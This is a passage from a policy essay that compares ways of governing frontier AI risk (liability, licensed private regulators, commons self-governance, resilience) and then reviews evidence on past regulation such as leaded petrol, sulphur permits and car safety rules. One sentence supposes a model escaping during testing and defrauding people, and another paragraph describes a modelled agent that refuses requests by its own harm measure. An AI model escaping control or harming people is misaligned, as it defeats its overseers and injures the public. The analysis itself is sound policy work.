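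Liability still works well for many chemical leaks, because the engineers know the tank, the neighbours notice the smell, and there is only one factory upstream. It works much less well for a chemical that causes cancer thirty years later, because by then the victims may not know which factory to blame and the company may have closed.

A catastrophic AI accident is harder still for liability to prevent. Suppose that a *frontier AI developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, is worth 500 billion dollars, and that an accident would do 10 trillion dollars of damage. A safety measure costing 1 billion would cut the chance of the accident by a tenth of a percentage point. That is worth 10 billion to society but saves the company only 0.5 billion in expected losses, so a company that cared only about money would skip it. Victims might also struggle to trace the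 harm to a particular model, and supervising a handful of developers would cost very little compared with such a loss. Only the knowledge condition favours liability, and only to a limited extent. The developer knows its models better than any official does, but nobody has much experience of catastrophic AI accidents because none has happened.

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for some of the risk in advance. But insurers can go bankrupt too, and they need some way to price the risk. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made insurance unaffordable, and sometimes unavailable, for makers of vaccines and aeroplanes, among many others. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a small AI accident could easily have been a catastrophe, so that the company pays for the larger risk while it still has the money. This is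 a good answer to the problem of bankruptcy, but it works only if small accidents come first. It also requires juries to estimate how close an accident came to catastrophe, and the reason for preferring liability to regulation was that officials find such risks hard to estimate.

Ball has other doubts about courts. Only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85 per cent under a special scheme for vaccine injuries. Most of the rest goes on lawyers and administration. He particularly objects to making developers pay for what customers do with their models, just as a telephone company can't be sued because a fraudster used the phone. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If Manus did harm, Anthropic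 would be the easiest target, however small its share of the blame. But Ball would hold a developer liable if its own model escaped during testing and began defrauding people.

Shavell concluded that liability and regulation often work best together. Even a system based purely on liability needs courts that can force companies to hand over evidence and pay damages, and a legislature if insurance is to be compulsory. For damage that no company could pay for, it also needs a rule that applies before the harm occurs.

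### Private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose to split the regulator's job in two. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn broad goals into tests for AI. Industry bodies that set standards have more of that skill, but nobody elected them to decide how much safety to give up for faster progress. In a *regulatory market*, the government therefore chooses the goals and private organisations compete to find ways of reaching them:

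1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate at which banks' software approves fraudulent transactions, or a reasonably low rate of accidents for driverless cars.
2. Private organisations apply to the government for a licence to regulate, and have to show that their methods achieve the outcome. In an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield allowed for both businesses and non-profit bodies.
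3. Every company in the field must buy the services of a licensed regulator. It can choose among several, and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets requirements, monitors its customers and penalises violations. A regulator of banks might write software that continually samples their transactions.
5. The government audits the private regulators to check that they achieve the outcome.

A private regulator that finds a cheaper way to prevent fraud will attract customers, so officials don't have to know the best method themselves. This partly answers Hayek's objection that useful knowledge is scattered.

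The scheme works best when the outcome is easy to count. Banks handle so many transactions that a year's figures would show whether a regulator was doing its job. Catastrophes are too rare to judge a regulator this way. If a careless regulator leaves a 2 per cent chance of disaster every year, there is still an 82 per cent chance of no disaster in ten years. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead of its results, which requires the technical skill that Hadfield and Clark say it lacks.

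Ball's scheme borrows from theirs but is voluntary. A legislature creates a commission, with some members from government science agencies and others from outside government, and the commission licenses private bodies that are technically competent and independent of the industry. A developer can ask one of these bodies for a certificate. The body publishes standards for safety and security, and checks once a year that the developer meets them. A certified developer is protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The developer loses this protection if the private body finds that it no longer complies, and the protection never covers recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. The commission audits the private bodies and periodically decides whether to renew their licences.

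Ball prefers several private bodies to one public agency partly because he expects many groups to lobby a single agency. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could lose income to AI, and any of them might press the agency to slow AI down. He also fears that Congress would underfund an agency even if both parties supported it. The bureau that enforces American limits on exports of AI chips had support from both parties but still worked with outdated computer systems.

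A developer will join only if it fears lawsuits enough to want protection from them. A developer worth 500 billion dollars could not pay the other 9.5 trillion of a 10-trillion claim, so it gains nothing from being protected against that part. Its incentive to join therefore stops growing once the potential damage exceeds what the company is worth. The scheme also removes a threat that made developers careful, so the public gains only if the private standards lead to more care than the threat of lawsuits did. Ball suggests a variant that limits full protection to incidents below some threshold, such as 500 million dollars of damage. Above it, courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but victims could try to prove otherwise.

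A danger in both schemes is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. In Ball's scheme, the commission can revoke the licence of a private body that ignores violations. All the developers that body has certified then lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong, so each developer has a reason to avoid a body known for certifying careless rivals.

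The strength of this reason depends on how much the developer saves, how likely a shutdown is and how much the developer would then lose. If a lenient body saves a developer 10 million dollars a year, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the commission will shut that body down, the developer should go elsewhere only if losing its protection from lawsuits would cost it more than 500 million. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to keep it for serious misconduct. Revocation may also be hardest to use against the largest offender. If one body had certified nearly the whole industry, shutting it down would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once, and the commission might well be unwilling to do that.

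The government could also change how private regulators earn their money. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a regulatory market and warns against paying regulators only when they catch a violation. Companies learn how closely the regulators look and adjust their behaviour, which leaves regulators with little reason to invest in better tests. In the model, the market works better if the government pays regulators by default and withholds payment only when it discovers that they missed something they should have caught. But the government can discover this only by inspecting some of the companies itself.

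Private regulation thus reduces officials' workload more than it reduces what they need to know. Companies could also capture the licensing commission, just as they can an ordinary agency. Ball suggests protections for the private bodies, such as making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion who come from the industry. The commission would need similar protections.

### Governing a shared resource

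Alexander looked for a coordinator above the competition because he thought nobody inside it could stop. In one of his imaginary traps, everybody has to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or complains. They all hate the system, but each expects the others to enforce it. Nintil replies that sooner or later somebody would admit to their family over dinner that the rules were absurd. Their relatives wouldn't kill them, so the family would agree to stop, and the agreement would spread from one circle of friends to the next. Nintil also cites PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com, which ended an exhausting race against each other by merging in 2000.

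These examples show that Alexander's traps leave out a lot of ordinary decency and common sense, but the examples involve only relatives, friends or two companies. Alexander's original fish-farm story has a thousand farms, and a farmer who was only 5 per cent less selfish would still switch off her filter there, just as she would on the two-farm lake. Mergers also remove the competition that protects customers.

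The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found better evidence that people can escape such traps without being unusually selfless. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that share pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, including Törbel, a Swiss village whose farmers have shared mountain pastures for more than five centuries. Each farmer gains by sending up another cow, but they all lose if the cows eat too much grass. A rule from 1517 says that no citizen may send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter. The villagers can apply this rule without measuring the grass, and neighbours can easily see how many cows a farmer has. A local official fines anyone who breaks the rule and keeps half of the fine, which gives him a reason to check.

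Ostrom compared cases of success and failure and identified eight *design principles* that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
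5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
7. The government respects their right to organise.
8. In larger systems, small groups manage local matters within bigger organisations.

The last of these is a form of *polycentric governance*, which means rule-making by many overlapping bodies with no single centre.

Some of this would suit frontier AI developers. There are few of them, so it is easy to say who belongs to the group, and their engineers understand one another's work better than an outside inspector would. They also have the beginnings of an organisation in the Frontier Model Forum, and Ball reports that they have started to share safety information through it.

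Ostrom chose cases in which users could seriously harm one another, and deliberately left out those in which they could do major harm to outsiders. A farmer in Törbel who overgrazes the pasture harms his own neighbours' livelihoods, and they have a vote. A group of AI developers, by contrast, could agree on a rule that suited every member and still put everyone else at risk. To satisfy the third principle, the group would have to give a say to the people its products affect. That could mean billions of people, who would need representatives, and governments already claim to represent them.

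Speed is a further problem. Törbel's farmers could adjust their rules over generations because a bad summer did limited damage and the grass grew back. Starting with small penalties also assumes that the community will survive the first offence. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) adapts Ostrom's kind of institution to harm that people can't undo. In its version, monitoring means predicting harm, and limits on requests that look risky replace small penalties for past offences.

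Lewis-Sandy builds these functions into an AI agent, which compares the likely harm of each request with the harm of refusing it and may propose a safer version. This agent competes for users with one that only tries to please them, while the community keeps a record of the harm done. In the model, the careful agent wins under certain conditions, and its win is permanent. If its measure of harm differs too much from what the community values, people are stuck with an agent that makes them worse off. Relying on predicted harm therefore brings back the bad proxy problem, without the repeated small corrections that kept Törbel's rules sensible.

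Self-government by AI companies would also depend on the law. Competitors who agree to slow down, or even exchange information, risk prosecution under competition law, so a public authority would have to permit the agreement and make sure it wasn't a cartel to raise prices. The authority would have to protect people outside the group too, and probably punish any member that left to race ahead alone.

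### Making society harder to damage

Courts, private regulators and cooperative agreements all work by changing what companies do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on protecting whatever could be harmed. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because people and organisations adapted slowly. They favour *resilience*, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It includes steps that people take before an accident or attack to limit the damage.

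Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. An AI model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a criminal or a marketing department. If its developer makes it refuse, honest customers lose its help, while criminals can still get what they need by asking for harmless-looking pieces separately. Filtering suspicious emails, blocking fraudulent websites and training employees works better, and also stops phishing by people who don't use AI. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor would guard against biological attacks mainly by controlling dangerous materials and equipment.

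They contrast this with *nonproliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models (those that anyone can download and run). A single leak could defeat it. Nonproliferation also concentrates the market, and a flaw in a model that everyone uses carries over to everything built on it.

Many of the policies they recommend would help however AI develops, such as protecting the press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring companies to report accidents, and shielding whistleblowers. They also favour open models and several regulators instead of one. They concede that these last two policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to move cautiously and be ready to change course. This is a large concession, because an open model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

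Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for regulation. They credit it with stopping steamboat operators, meatpackers and mining companies from competing by neglecting safety, because it made companies bear the cost of that neglect. Their main example from AI is driverless cars. Several federal, state and local bodies oversaw these fairly lightly, but could revoke a company's licence. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had a better safety record.

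They admit that social media went worse, because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm and regulators were slow to act. Resilience is also poorly suited to social media. A hospital can install better defences against a cyberattack, but a site that maximises watch time does its damage through people's own choice to keep watching. Media literacy may help them a little, but if the harm comes from the target the site is optimising for, somebody still has to change that target.

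Resilience also takes time to build. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers don't have to wait for the slow changes that delay AI's economic effects, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They argue that restrictions wouldn't give defenders much time either, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To enforce nonproliferation, a government would have to control which models anyone may publish, and they think enforcement would require more with each advance. They see some value in testing models before release, since a few months' warning would let defenders prepare. Temporary restrictions would therefore support resilience more than compete with it, provided that defenders use the extra months.

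This alternative to a central regulator requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to warn thousands of local organisations and help them respond. Kapoor and Narayanan say the American government has mostly failed to carry it out so far. Congress hasn't even required the transparency and audits that both they and people more worried about AI support. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that restrictions on AI companies are tempting partly because a president can impose them alone.

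Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They therefore put reform of institutions near the centre of their programme. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the wish to preserve existing institutions as they are. In medicine, for example, enthusiasts predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptics' point but ask how to speed up the trials, perhaps by doing more testing in computer simulations. They also criticise resistance to driverless cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

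Someone still has to decide whether a simulation is good enough to replace part of a trial, and patients are unlikely to want the drug's manufacturer to do it. Resilience therefore needs public bodies in many places that can approve useful things quickly as well as stop harmful ones. A president can ban a model with one order but can't repair the computers in every small hospital that way.

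## Whether regulation has reduced harm

All the alternatives to a central regulator leave some work for public authorities, so it matters how well their rules have performed. Harm often falls after a rule takes effect, but it may have been falling already. If deaths drop from 100 to 70 in a regulated country and from 100 to 80 in a similar country with no rule, the rule prevented about 10 deaths, not 30. Usually there is no such comparison country, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the rule, and most disputes about whether a regulation worked are about that estimate.

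### Half a century of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is an unusually complete case because the record covers both fifty years of almost no regulation and the rules that ended its use. In the early 1920s, General Motors engineers found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from "knocking" (burning fuel too early), which allowed more powerful cars. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

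Warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, describe a letter of October 1922 in which a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. One official wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and advised relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that nobody had collected any experimental data, but that the average street would probably be free of lead.

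General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes. The first contract left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By the summer of 1924, the newly formed Ethyl Corporation, which sold the fuel, had obtained the right to approve any paper before publication. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their internal letters, in case a newspaper got hold of them.

In October 1924, tetraethyl lead killed five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and gave 35 others tremors, hallucinations and similar symptoms. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines published preliminary findings that the public was in no danger.

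The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, where a representative of Ethyl described the additive as an "apparent gift of God" that would save oil. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would build up so slowly that almost every car would depend on leaded petrol "before the public and the government awaken to the situation". He wanted the companies to prove the additive was safe. Most of the public health experts present thought it unfair to ban a product without proof of harm.

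Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months they examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. They also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research. Sales resumed, but the government never funded the research, and Ethyl's own scientists did it instead.

Robert Kehoe was the leading figure among these scientists, and Collingridge named the problem of relying on a mistaken authority after him. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, writes that Kehoe had an almost complete monopoly on lead data for decades. Kehoe found lead in factory workers who didn't handle the additive, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics said the factory had contaminated these men too, he tested villagers in rural Mexico and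 found lead in them. But the villagers ate from pottery that contained lead, and Kehoe never had an unexposed group for comparison.

The geochemist Clair Patterson was measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth, but stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he built an extremely clean laboratory. He later used such methods to study ancient mummies, deep-sea tuna and Greenland ice, and showed that people in industrial societies carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. When visitors from Ethyl offered him research money, he lectured them on how their product was poisoning people. Afterwards, the Public Health Service didn't renew his contract. In 1966 Patterson and Kehoe both testified to a Senate committee, where Kehoe said he had more experience of the subject than anyone else alive.

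*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) attributes the lead industry's voluntary self-regulation to Kehoe's insistence on hard proof of harm. That requirement, though it sounds scientific, rewarded the industry for not looking for harm, since only the industry was paying for data.

### The phase-down and its effects

In February 1972 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting lead in petrol on health grounds. It interpreted the Clean Air Act as allowing precautions without irrefutable evidence. Even so, the official in charge had trouble finding scientists who would publicly support the proposal, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*.

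New cars from the 1975 model year had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust. Lead ruins a converter, so the EPA required unleaded petrol for these cars and made filling stations sell it. The agency also limited the average lead content of each refinery's petrol, but this limit was delayed until 1979.

The Reagan administration announced a review of the lead rules in 1981. Loeb writes in *Leading the Charge* that everyone expected it to weaken them. In October 1982 the EPA tightened them instead, partly because of new evidence on health. Another reason, according to Newell and Rogers (2003) in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, was that several large refiners had already invested in making petrol with less lead. They would lose their advantage if the government dropped the rules, and gain if it ended the exemptions for small refiners. These refiners were what Yandle calls bootleggers,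 businesses that support a regulation because they profit from it, and their support benefited children's health.

Small refiners faced much higher costs, and the EPA helped them by letting refineries trade lead credits. Suppose the limit is 1.1 grams of lead per gallon and two refineries each make 10 million gallons of leaded petrol. One uses only 0.8 grams per gallon, which leaves it 3 million grams below its limit. It can sell this margin as credits to the other, which may then use 1.4 grams per gallon. The average is still 1.1, and the refinery that can remove lead more cheaply removes more of it. The EPA cut the limit to 0.5 grams in 1985 and 0.1 in 1986. It also let refiners save unused credits from 1985 for use in the next two years, which led many to remove lead early.

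The scheme had a loophole that let filling stations earn credits without removing any lead. Because the limit was a ratio of lead to fuel, they could meet it by diluting their petrol. If a station added 100 gallons of alcohol to 1,000 gallons of petrol containing 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, the average fell to 1 gram, and the station could sell credits for 110 grams. The EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries, but by early 1986 it was also receiving them from some 600 of these blenders. Their reports were often full of errors, and the EPA's computer system couldn't handle the load. As one would expect from Ashby's law, the rule had created disturbances that the regulator had no response ready for. Newell and Rogers think the flexible scheme probably led to more violations, though they also credit it with saving hundreds of millions of dollars.

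Lead from petrol was already falling as drivers replaced old cars with new ones that ran on unleaded. Newell and Rogers report an estimate that the limits on refineries accounted for about 36 per cent of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons of lead. Regulation as a whole accounted for more, because other rules had led to the new cars needing unleaded petrol. But the EPA had required unleaded petrol to protect catalytic converters, so some of the benefit to children's brains was a by-product of smog policy.

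American children aged one to five averaged 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1978 and less than 5 by 1990, according to Our World in Data's *Many countries have achieved an impressive reduction in lead poisoning*. The United States removed lead from household paint and plumbing in these years as well as from petrol, so the change to petrol may not explain the whole decline. In *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022) gathered studies from many countries with repeated measurements of blood lead, and found that it fell in every country that removed lead from petrol. An earlier review of 17 such studies had found a median correlation of 0.94 between blood lead and lead in petrol.

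No country removed lead from petrol as an experiment, so this evidence consists of parallel declines in petrol lead and blood lead, and some cases don't fit. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead dropped between 1978 and 1984 although the concentration in petrol hadn't changed. In Mumbai, the concentration in petrol fell by half while blood lead stayed about the same, but people were also burning twice as much petrol, so this apparent exception supports the connection. The timing, the number of countries and the known path from exhaust to lungs leave little doubt that the rules worked.

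Regulation didn't end lead poisoning. American health departments screened 502,900 children in 1980 and identified 26,500 with lead toxicity. The CDC, the national public health agency, pointed to old paint and lead already in dust and soil as sources. Other countries took much longer to act. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, 99 years after the fuel was introduced. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reported a United Nations estimate that the worldwide phase-out prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

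A government bureau gave a company a veto over the bureau's research, officials knew only what the industry told them, and the correction came fifty years late. Critics of regulation can cite these failures, but each led to too little regulation, the pattern that Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. For most of those years petrol companies had roughly the freedom that Thierer recommends, and trial and error didn't reveal the harm, because nobody can see a child lose a few points of IQ. Lawsuits would hardly have helped either, since no parent could have traced the damage to a particular refinery. The episode is strong evidence against trusting an agency simply because it is public. The information that finally changed policy came from a geologist who didn't depend on the industry.

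### Sulphur dioxide and cheap coal

Congress created the American market in sulphur dioxide permits in 1990 to reduce acid rain, but most of the benefit came from people breathing fewer fine particles. Schmalensee and Stavins list this as one of the system's ironies in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, and judge that the system performed well.

From 1995, the power stations with the highest emissions had to hold a permit for every ton they released, and could buy and sell permits. Nearly all other large fossil-fuel stations joined in 2000. Instruments in the chimneys recorded emissions continuously. For each ton not covered by a permit, a company automatically paid 2,000 dollars, adjusted for inflation, and lost one permit from the next year's supply. Since a permit usually cost between 100 and 200 dollars in the 1990s, hardly anyone chose to pay the penalty.

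The effect of this programme is hard to measure because cheaper rail freight was also reducing emissions. In 1980 Congress freed railways to set their own rates, and it became much cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest. Power stations there began to burn it to save money. The economists Denny Ellerman and Juan-Pablo Montero found in 1998 that this was the main reason emissions fell between 1985 and 1993, before the cap began. Attributing the whole decline between 1985 and 2000 to the cap therefore overstates its effect.

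Emissions then dropped abruptly in 1995. The stations covered that year had permits for 8.7 million tons but released only 5.3 million, because they were saving permits for the stricter limits of 2000. Schmalensee, Ellerman and other economists estimated what the same stations would have emitted without the cap, given how cheap western coal had become, and concluded that the cap had cut emissions by roughly 4 million tons that year. Cheap coal explains much of the earlier decline and part of the cap's low cost, but it doesn't explain the sudden fall in 1995.

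The permit market collapsed after court decisions and the new rules that followed. A trading system depends on the government to maintain the limit, because nobody needs a permit if there is no limit.

### Whether drivers cancel out safer cars

Outside events caused some of the fall in sulphur dioxide that might be credited to the rule. People can also respond to a rule in a way that cancels its benefit. Peltzman, the economist who corrected Stigler's theory of capture, argued in 1975 that this had happened with car safety. From the late 1960s, American cars had to have seat belts, steering columns that collapse in a crash and other protective features. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without them. Peltzman used the trend in deaths before the rules to predict deaths afterwards, and found that actual deaths were no lower than predicted. He suggested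 that drivers who felt safer drove less carefully.

Suppose 100 people in cars and 20 pedestrians die each year, and new equipment cuts the risk to people in cars by a fifth.

| | Deaths in cars | Pedestrian deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| After, if people drive as before | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After, if crashes rise by 10 per cent | 88 | 22 | 110 |
| After, if crashes rise by 20 per cent | 96 | 24 | 120 |

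Crashes would have to rise by 20 per cent to cancel the benefit. Even then, the rule would have created an externality by shifting some deaths from people in cars to pedestrians. Peltzman reported signs of such a shift in his figures over time, but not when he compared states.

Later tests found that riskier driving offset much less of the benefit of safety equipment than Peltzman claimed. The injury researcher Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman had counted motorcyclists among the people outside cars, at a time when motorcycling was growing fast for unrelated reasons. In 1984 the economists Robert Crandall and John Graham found some evidence of riskier driving, but a much larger direct benefit from the equipment. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied the related laws that make people wear seat belts. American states adopted these laws at different times, so Cohen and Einav could compare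 states with and without them in the same year, which Peltzman could not do for the equipment rules. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, though by much less than the government's road safety agency had assumed, and found no significant sign that it made people drive carelessly.

That agency estimated in 2015 that safety technology had saved more than 600,000 American lives since 1960. It based the estimate on how well each device protects people in a crash, so the total would be too high if drivers did take more risks. The total also includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted before any rule required it. Peltzman was right that engineers' estimates need checking against what people do, but the evidence from those checks is mostly against his conclusion.

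### Searching 1,500 climate policies

*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) looked first for large falls in emissions and then for policies, whereas the studies of lead, sulphur and cars started with a rule that somebody already thought important. It covered carbon dioxide from buildings, transport, industry and electricity in 41 countries, which together produce 81 per cent of the world's emissions. For each sector in each country, it modelled the emissions expected given the country's economy, population, weather and long-term trend, and what was happening in similar countries. A computer then searched for "breaks", points at which emissions fell well below that level and stayed there, without any information about when policies had begun. Stechemesser and colleagues compared the breaks with a database of about 1,500 policies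 from 1998 to 2022 only after this search.

| Sector | Large breaks found | Average fall in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 24 | 22.7% |
| Transport | 19 | 12.6% |
| Industry | 16 | 18.4% |
| Electricity | 10 | 26.0% |

Of these 69 breaks, 63 came within two years of a new or stricter policy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1,500 policies were spread over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years. Each sector in each country therefore got one about every 2.7 years on average, so a break on a random date would often have fallen near one. The link is more convincing where other research supports it. In Britain, for example, electricity emissions showed downward breaks in 2015 and 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013. Several earlier studies had also found that this price cut emissions.

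The study found 63 successes among 1,500 policies, but that doesn't mean 96 per cent of them failed, because most of the breaks followed more than one policy and the method detects only falls of at least 4.5 to 13 per cent, depending on the case. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, Michael Grubb of University College London said the method misses thousands of smaller efforts and their cumulative effect. Robin Lamboll of Imperial College London said most climate policies act slowly, by changing what people build or buy next. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics gave the example of Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which created the country's carbon budgets but caused no sudden break.

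Stechemesser and colleagues also compared policies used alone with policies used in combination. Bans and phase-outs in buildings, such as those on fossil-fuel heating, were associated with falls in emissions of about 32 per cent when they were part of a mix and 13 per cent when they stood alone. Subsidies and building codes likewise either had larger effects in a mix or appeared only in mixes. Taxation, by contrast, had about as large an effect alone as in combination. Which policies worked best together also varied. In the industrial sectors of richer countries, pricing alone accounted for 43 per cent of the successes. In the electricity sectors of developing countries, no pricing policies succeeded, which OECD's *What works* (2025) attributes partly to prices that were too low.

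These comparisons include only successful cases, so they show how common a combination of policies is among large falls in emissions, but not how often it fails. If ten countries combined a ban with a tax and nine achieved nothing, the tenth would still count in favour of combining them. A government that adopts five policies at once may also be more determined than one that adopts a single policy, which could explain part of the difference.

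Some evidence on carbon pricing avoids this selection of successful cases. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, screened 16,748 studies and kept 80 that compared emissions under a carbon price with an estimate of emissions without it. The 80 studies covered 21 schemes. On average, introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4 per cent.

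Researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect, which inflates an average like this one. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using only results from studies with enough data to detect a realistic effect reliably. That left about 30 per cent of the results, and the average effect fell to 6.8 per cent. They also judged that 46 per cent of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias in their design, but leaving these out hardly changed the average. An earlier review put the effect of carbon pricing at between 0 and 2 per cent, but it did not use a formal method to combine results.

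A cut of 6.8 per cent would often be too small for Stechemesser and colleagues' method to detect, so the two studies are compatible, and the 63 successes are better read as a minimum. But Stechemesser and colleagues also calculated that even if every sector in all 41 countries achieved one average-sized break before 2030, this would close only 26 per cent of the gap between expected emissions and the goals of the Paris Agreement.

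### Rules for systems that optimise attention

Governments have much less experience regulating watch time than smoke. In December 2025 Australia began requiring social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026 the country's online safety regulator announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

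That is evidence of a large response by the companies, but only weak evidence of how the rules affected children. Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so the total must include many duplicate or abandoned accounts. A 14-year-old who loses an account can open another with a false date of birth, or watch videos without logging in. The number of closed accounts is a proxy, and a platform under pressure to raise it will start with the accounts nobody uses.

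Evaluators can follow children just below and just above the age limit of 16, who are otherwise much alike, and see whether sleep or distress changes more in the younger group. But 16-year-olds whose younger friends have left a platform may use it less too. Both groups would then improve, and the comparison would understate the law's effect.

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates the design of platforms rather than the age of their users. Its clearest effect on a design so far was the withdrawal of a TikTok rewards scheme in 2024. TikTok had launched an app in France and Spain that gave people points for watching videos, which they could exchange for vouchers. The European Commission opened a case in April, and TikTok suspended the rewards within days. In August, less than four months after the case opened, TikTok made a legally binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

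This shows that the law can change what a platform does, but nobody knows how much harm the rewards would have done. The provisional findings against TikTok's infinite scroll and its "rabbit holes" don't show whether the law has reduced harm either, because they concern what the design may do to people and how well the company has assessed the risk. To measure the law's effect, researchers would need to compare similar users inside and outside the EU before and after a change of design. The platforms have the data for this, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to request such data from the largest platforms under the Act, which could at least prevent a monopoly like Kehoe's.

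### What the successes share, and who chose them

Lead and sulphur were favourable cases for a regulator in several ways that social media is not.

| | Where officials apply the rule | What they measure | What companies can do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | About 250 refineries | Grams of lead, checked against sales by additive makers | Refine petrol differently or use other additives |
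| Sulphur dioxide | Chimneys of large power stations | Tons, recorded continuously | Burn low-sulphur coal or clean the smoke |
| Car safety | Car makers | Performance in set tests | Fit known equipment |
| Social media feeds | A few large platforms | No agreed measure of harm | No agreed replacement for engagement |

Social media is hard to regulate because officials can't measure the harm directly. A gram of lead does much the same damage whoever sells it, but an hour of video may comfort one viewer and make another miserable. The number of companies isn't the problem, since there are fewer large platforms than there were refineries.

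Substitutes matter because they make compliance cheap, and companies sometimes deny that any exist. *Ethyl lead gas history* describes how executives in the 1920s falsely claimed that there was no alternative to leaded petrol. A regulator who believed them would have greatly overestimated the cost of a ban.

The sulphur programme's penalty was also hard to dispute. It was calculated from chimney monitor readings and a fixed price per ton, so officials didn't have to prove bad intentions and lobbyists had less to influence. Ellerman, Joskow and Harrison, who reviewed six American trading programmes, found that trading worked best when permits were clearly defined and companies could exchange them without case-by-case certification. The lead programme had looser rules on who could take part, which allowed the blenders to join.

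Selection bias makes it harder to draw lessons from this list. Harms that are easy to measure are easier to regulate, but it is also easier to tell whether rules about them worked, so they would dominate a list of proven successes even if rules about other harms worked just as well. The most famous cases, including the treaty that protects the ozone layer, are famous partly because they succeeded.

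Carbon pricing allows an estimate of how much this selection might matter. Governments had introduced 38 schemes by 2015, and Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found no study of the effects of 18 of them. If all 18 achieved nothing, which is a harsh assumption, and the other 20 each cut emissions by the corrected average of 6.8 per cent, the average over all 38 would be about 3.6 per cent. Selection could therefore have roughly doubled the apparent effect, but it couldn't account for all of it.

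The choice of dates can bias a list of successes as much as the choice of cases. American policy on leaded petrol looks like one of the great achievements of public health if it is judged only on the years from 1975 to 1995. But between 1923 and 1970, the government had several clear warnings, funded almost no research of its own and let children's exposure to lead grow.

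## How often capture defeats regulation

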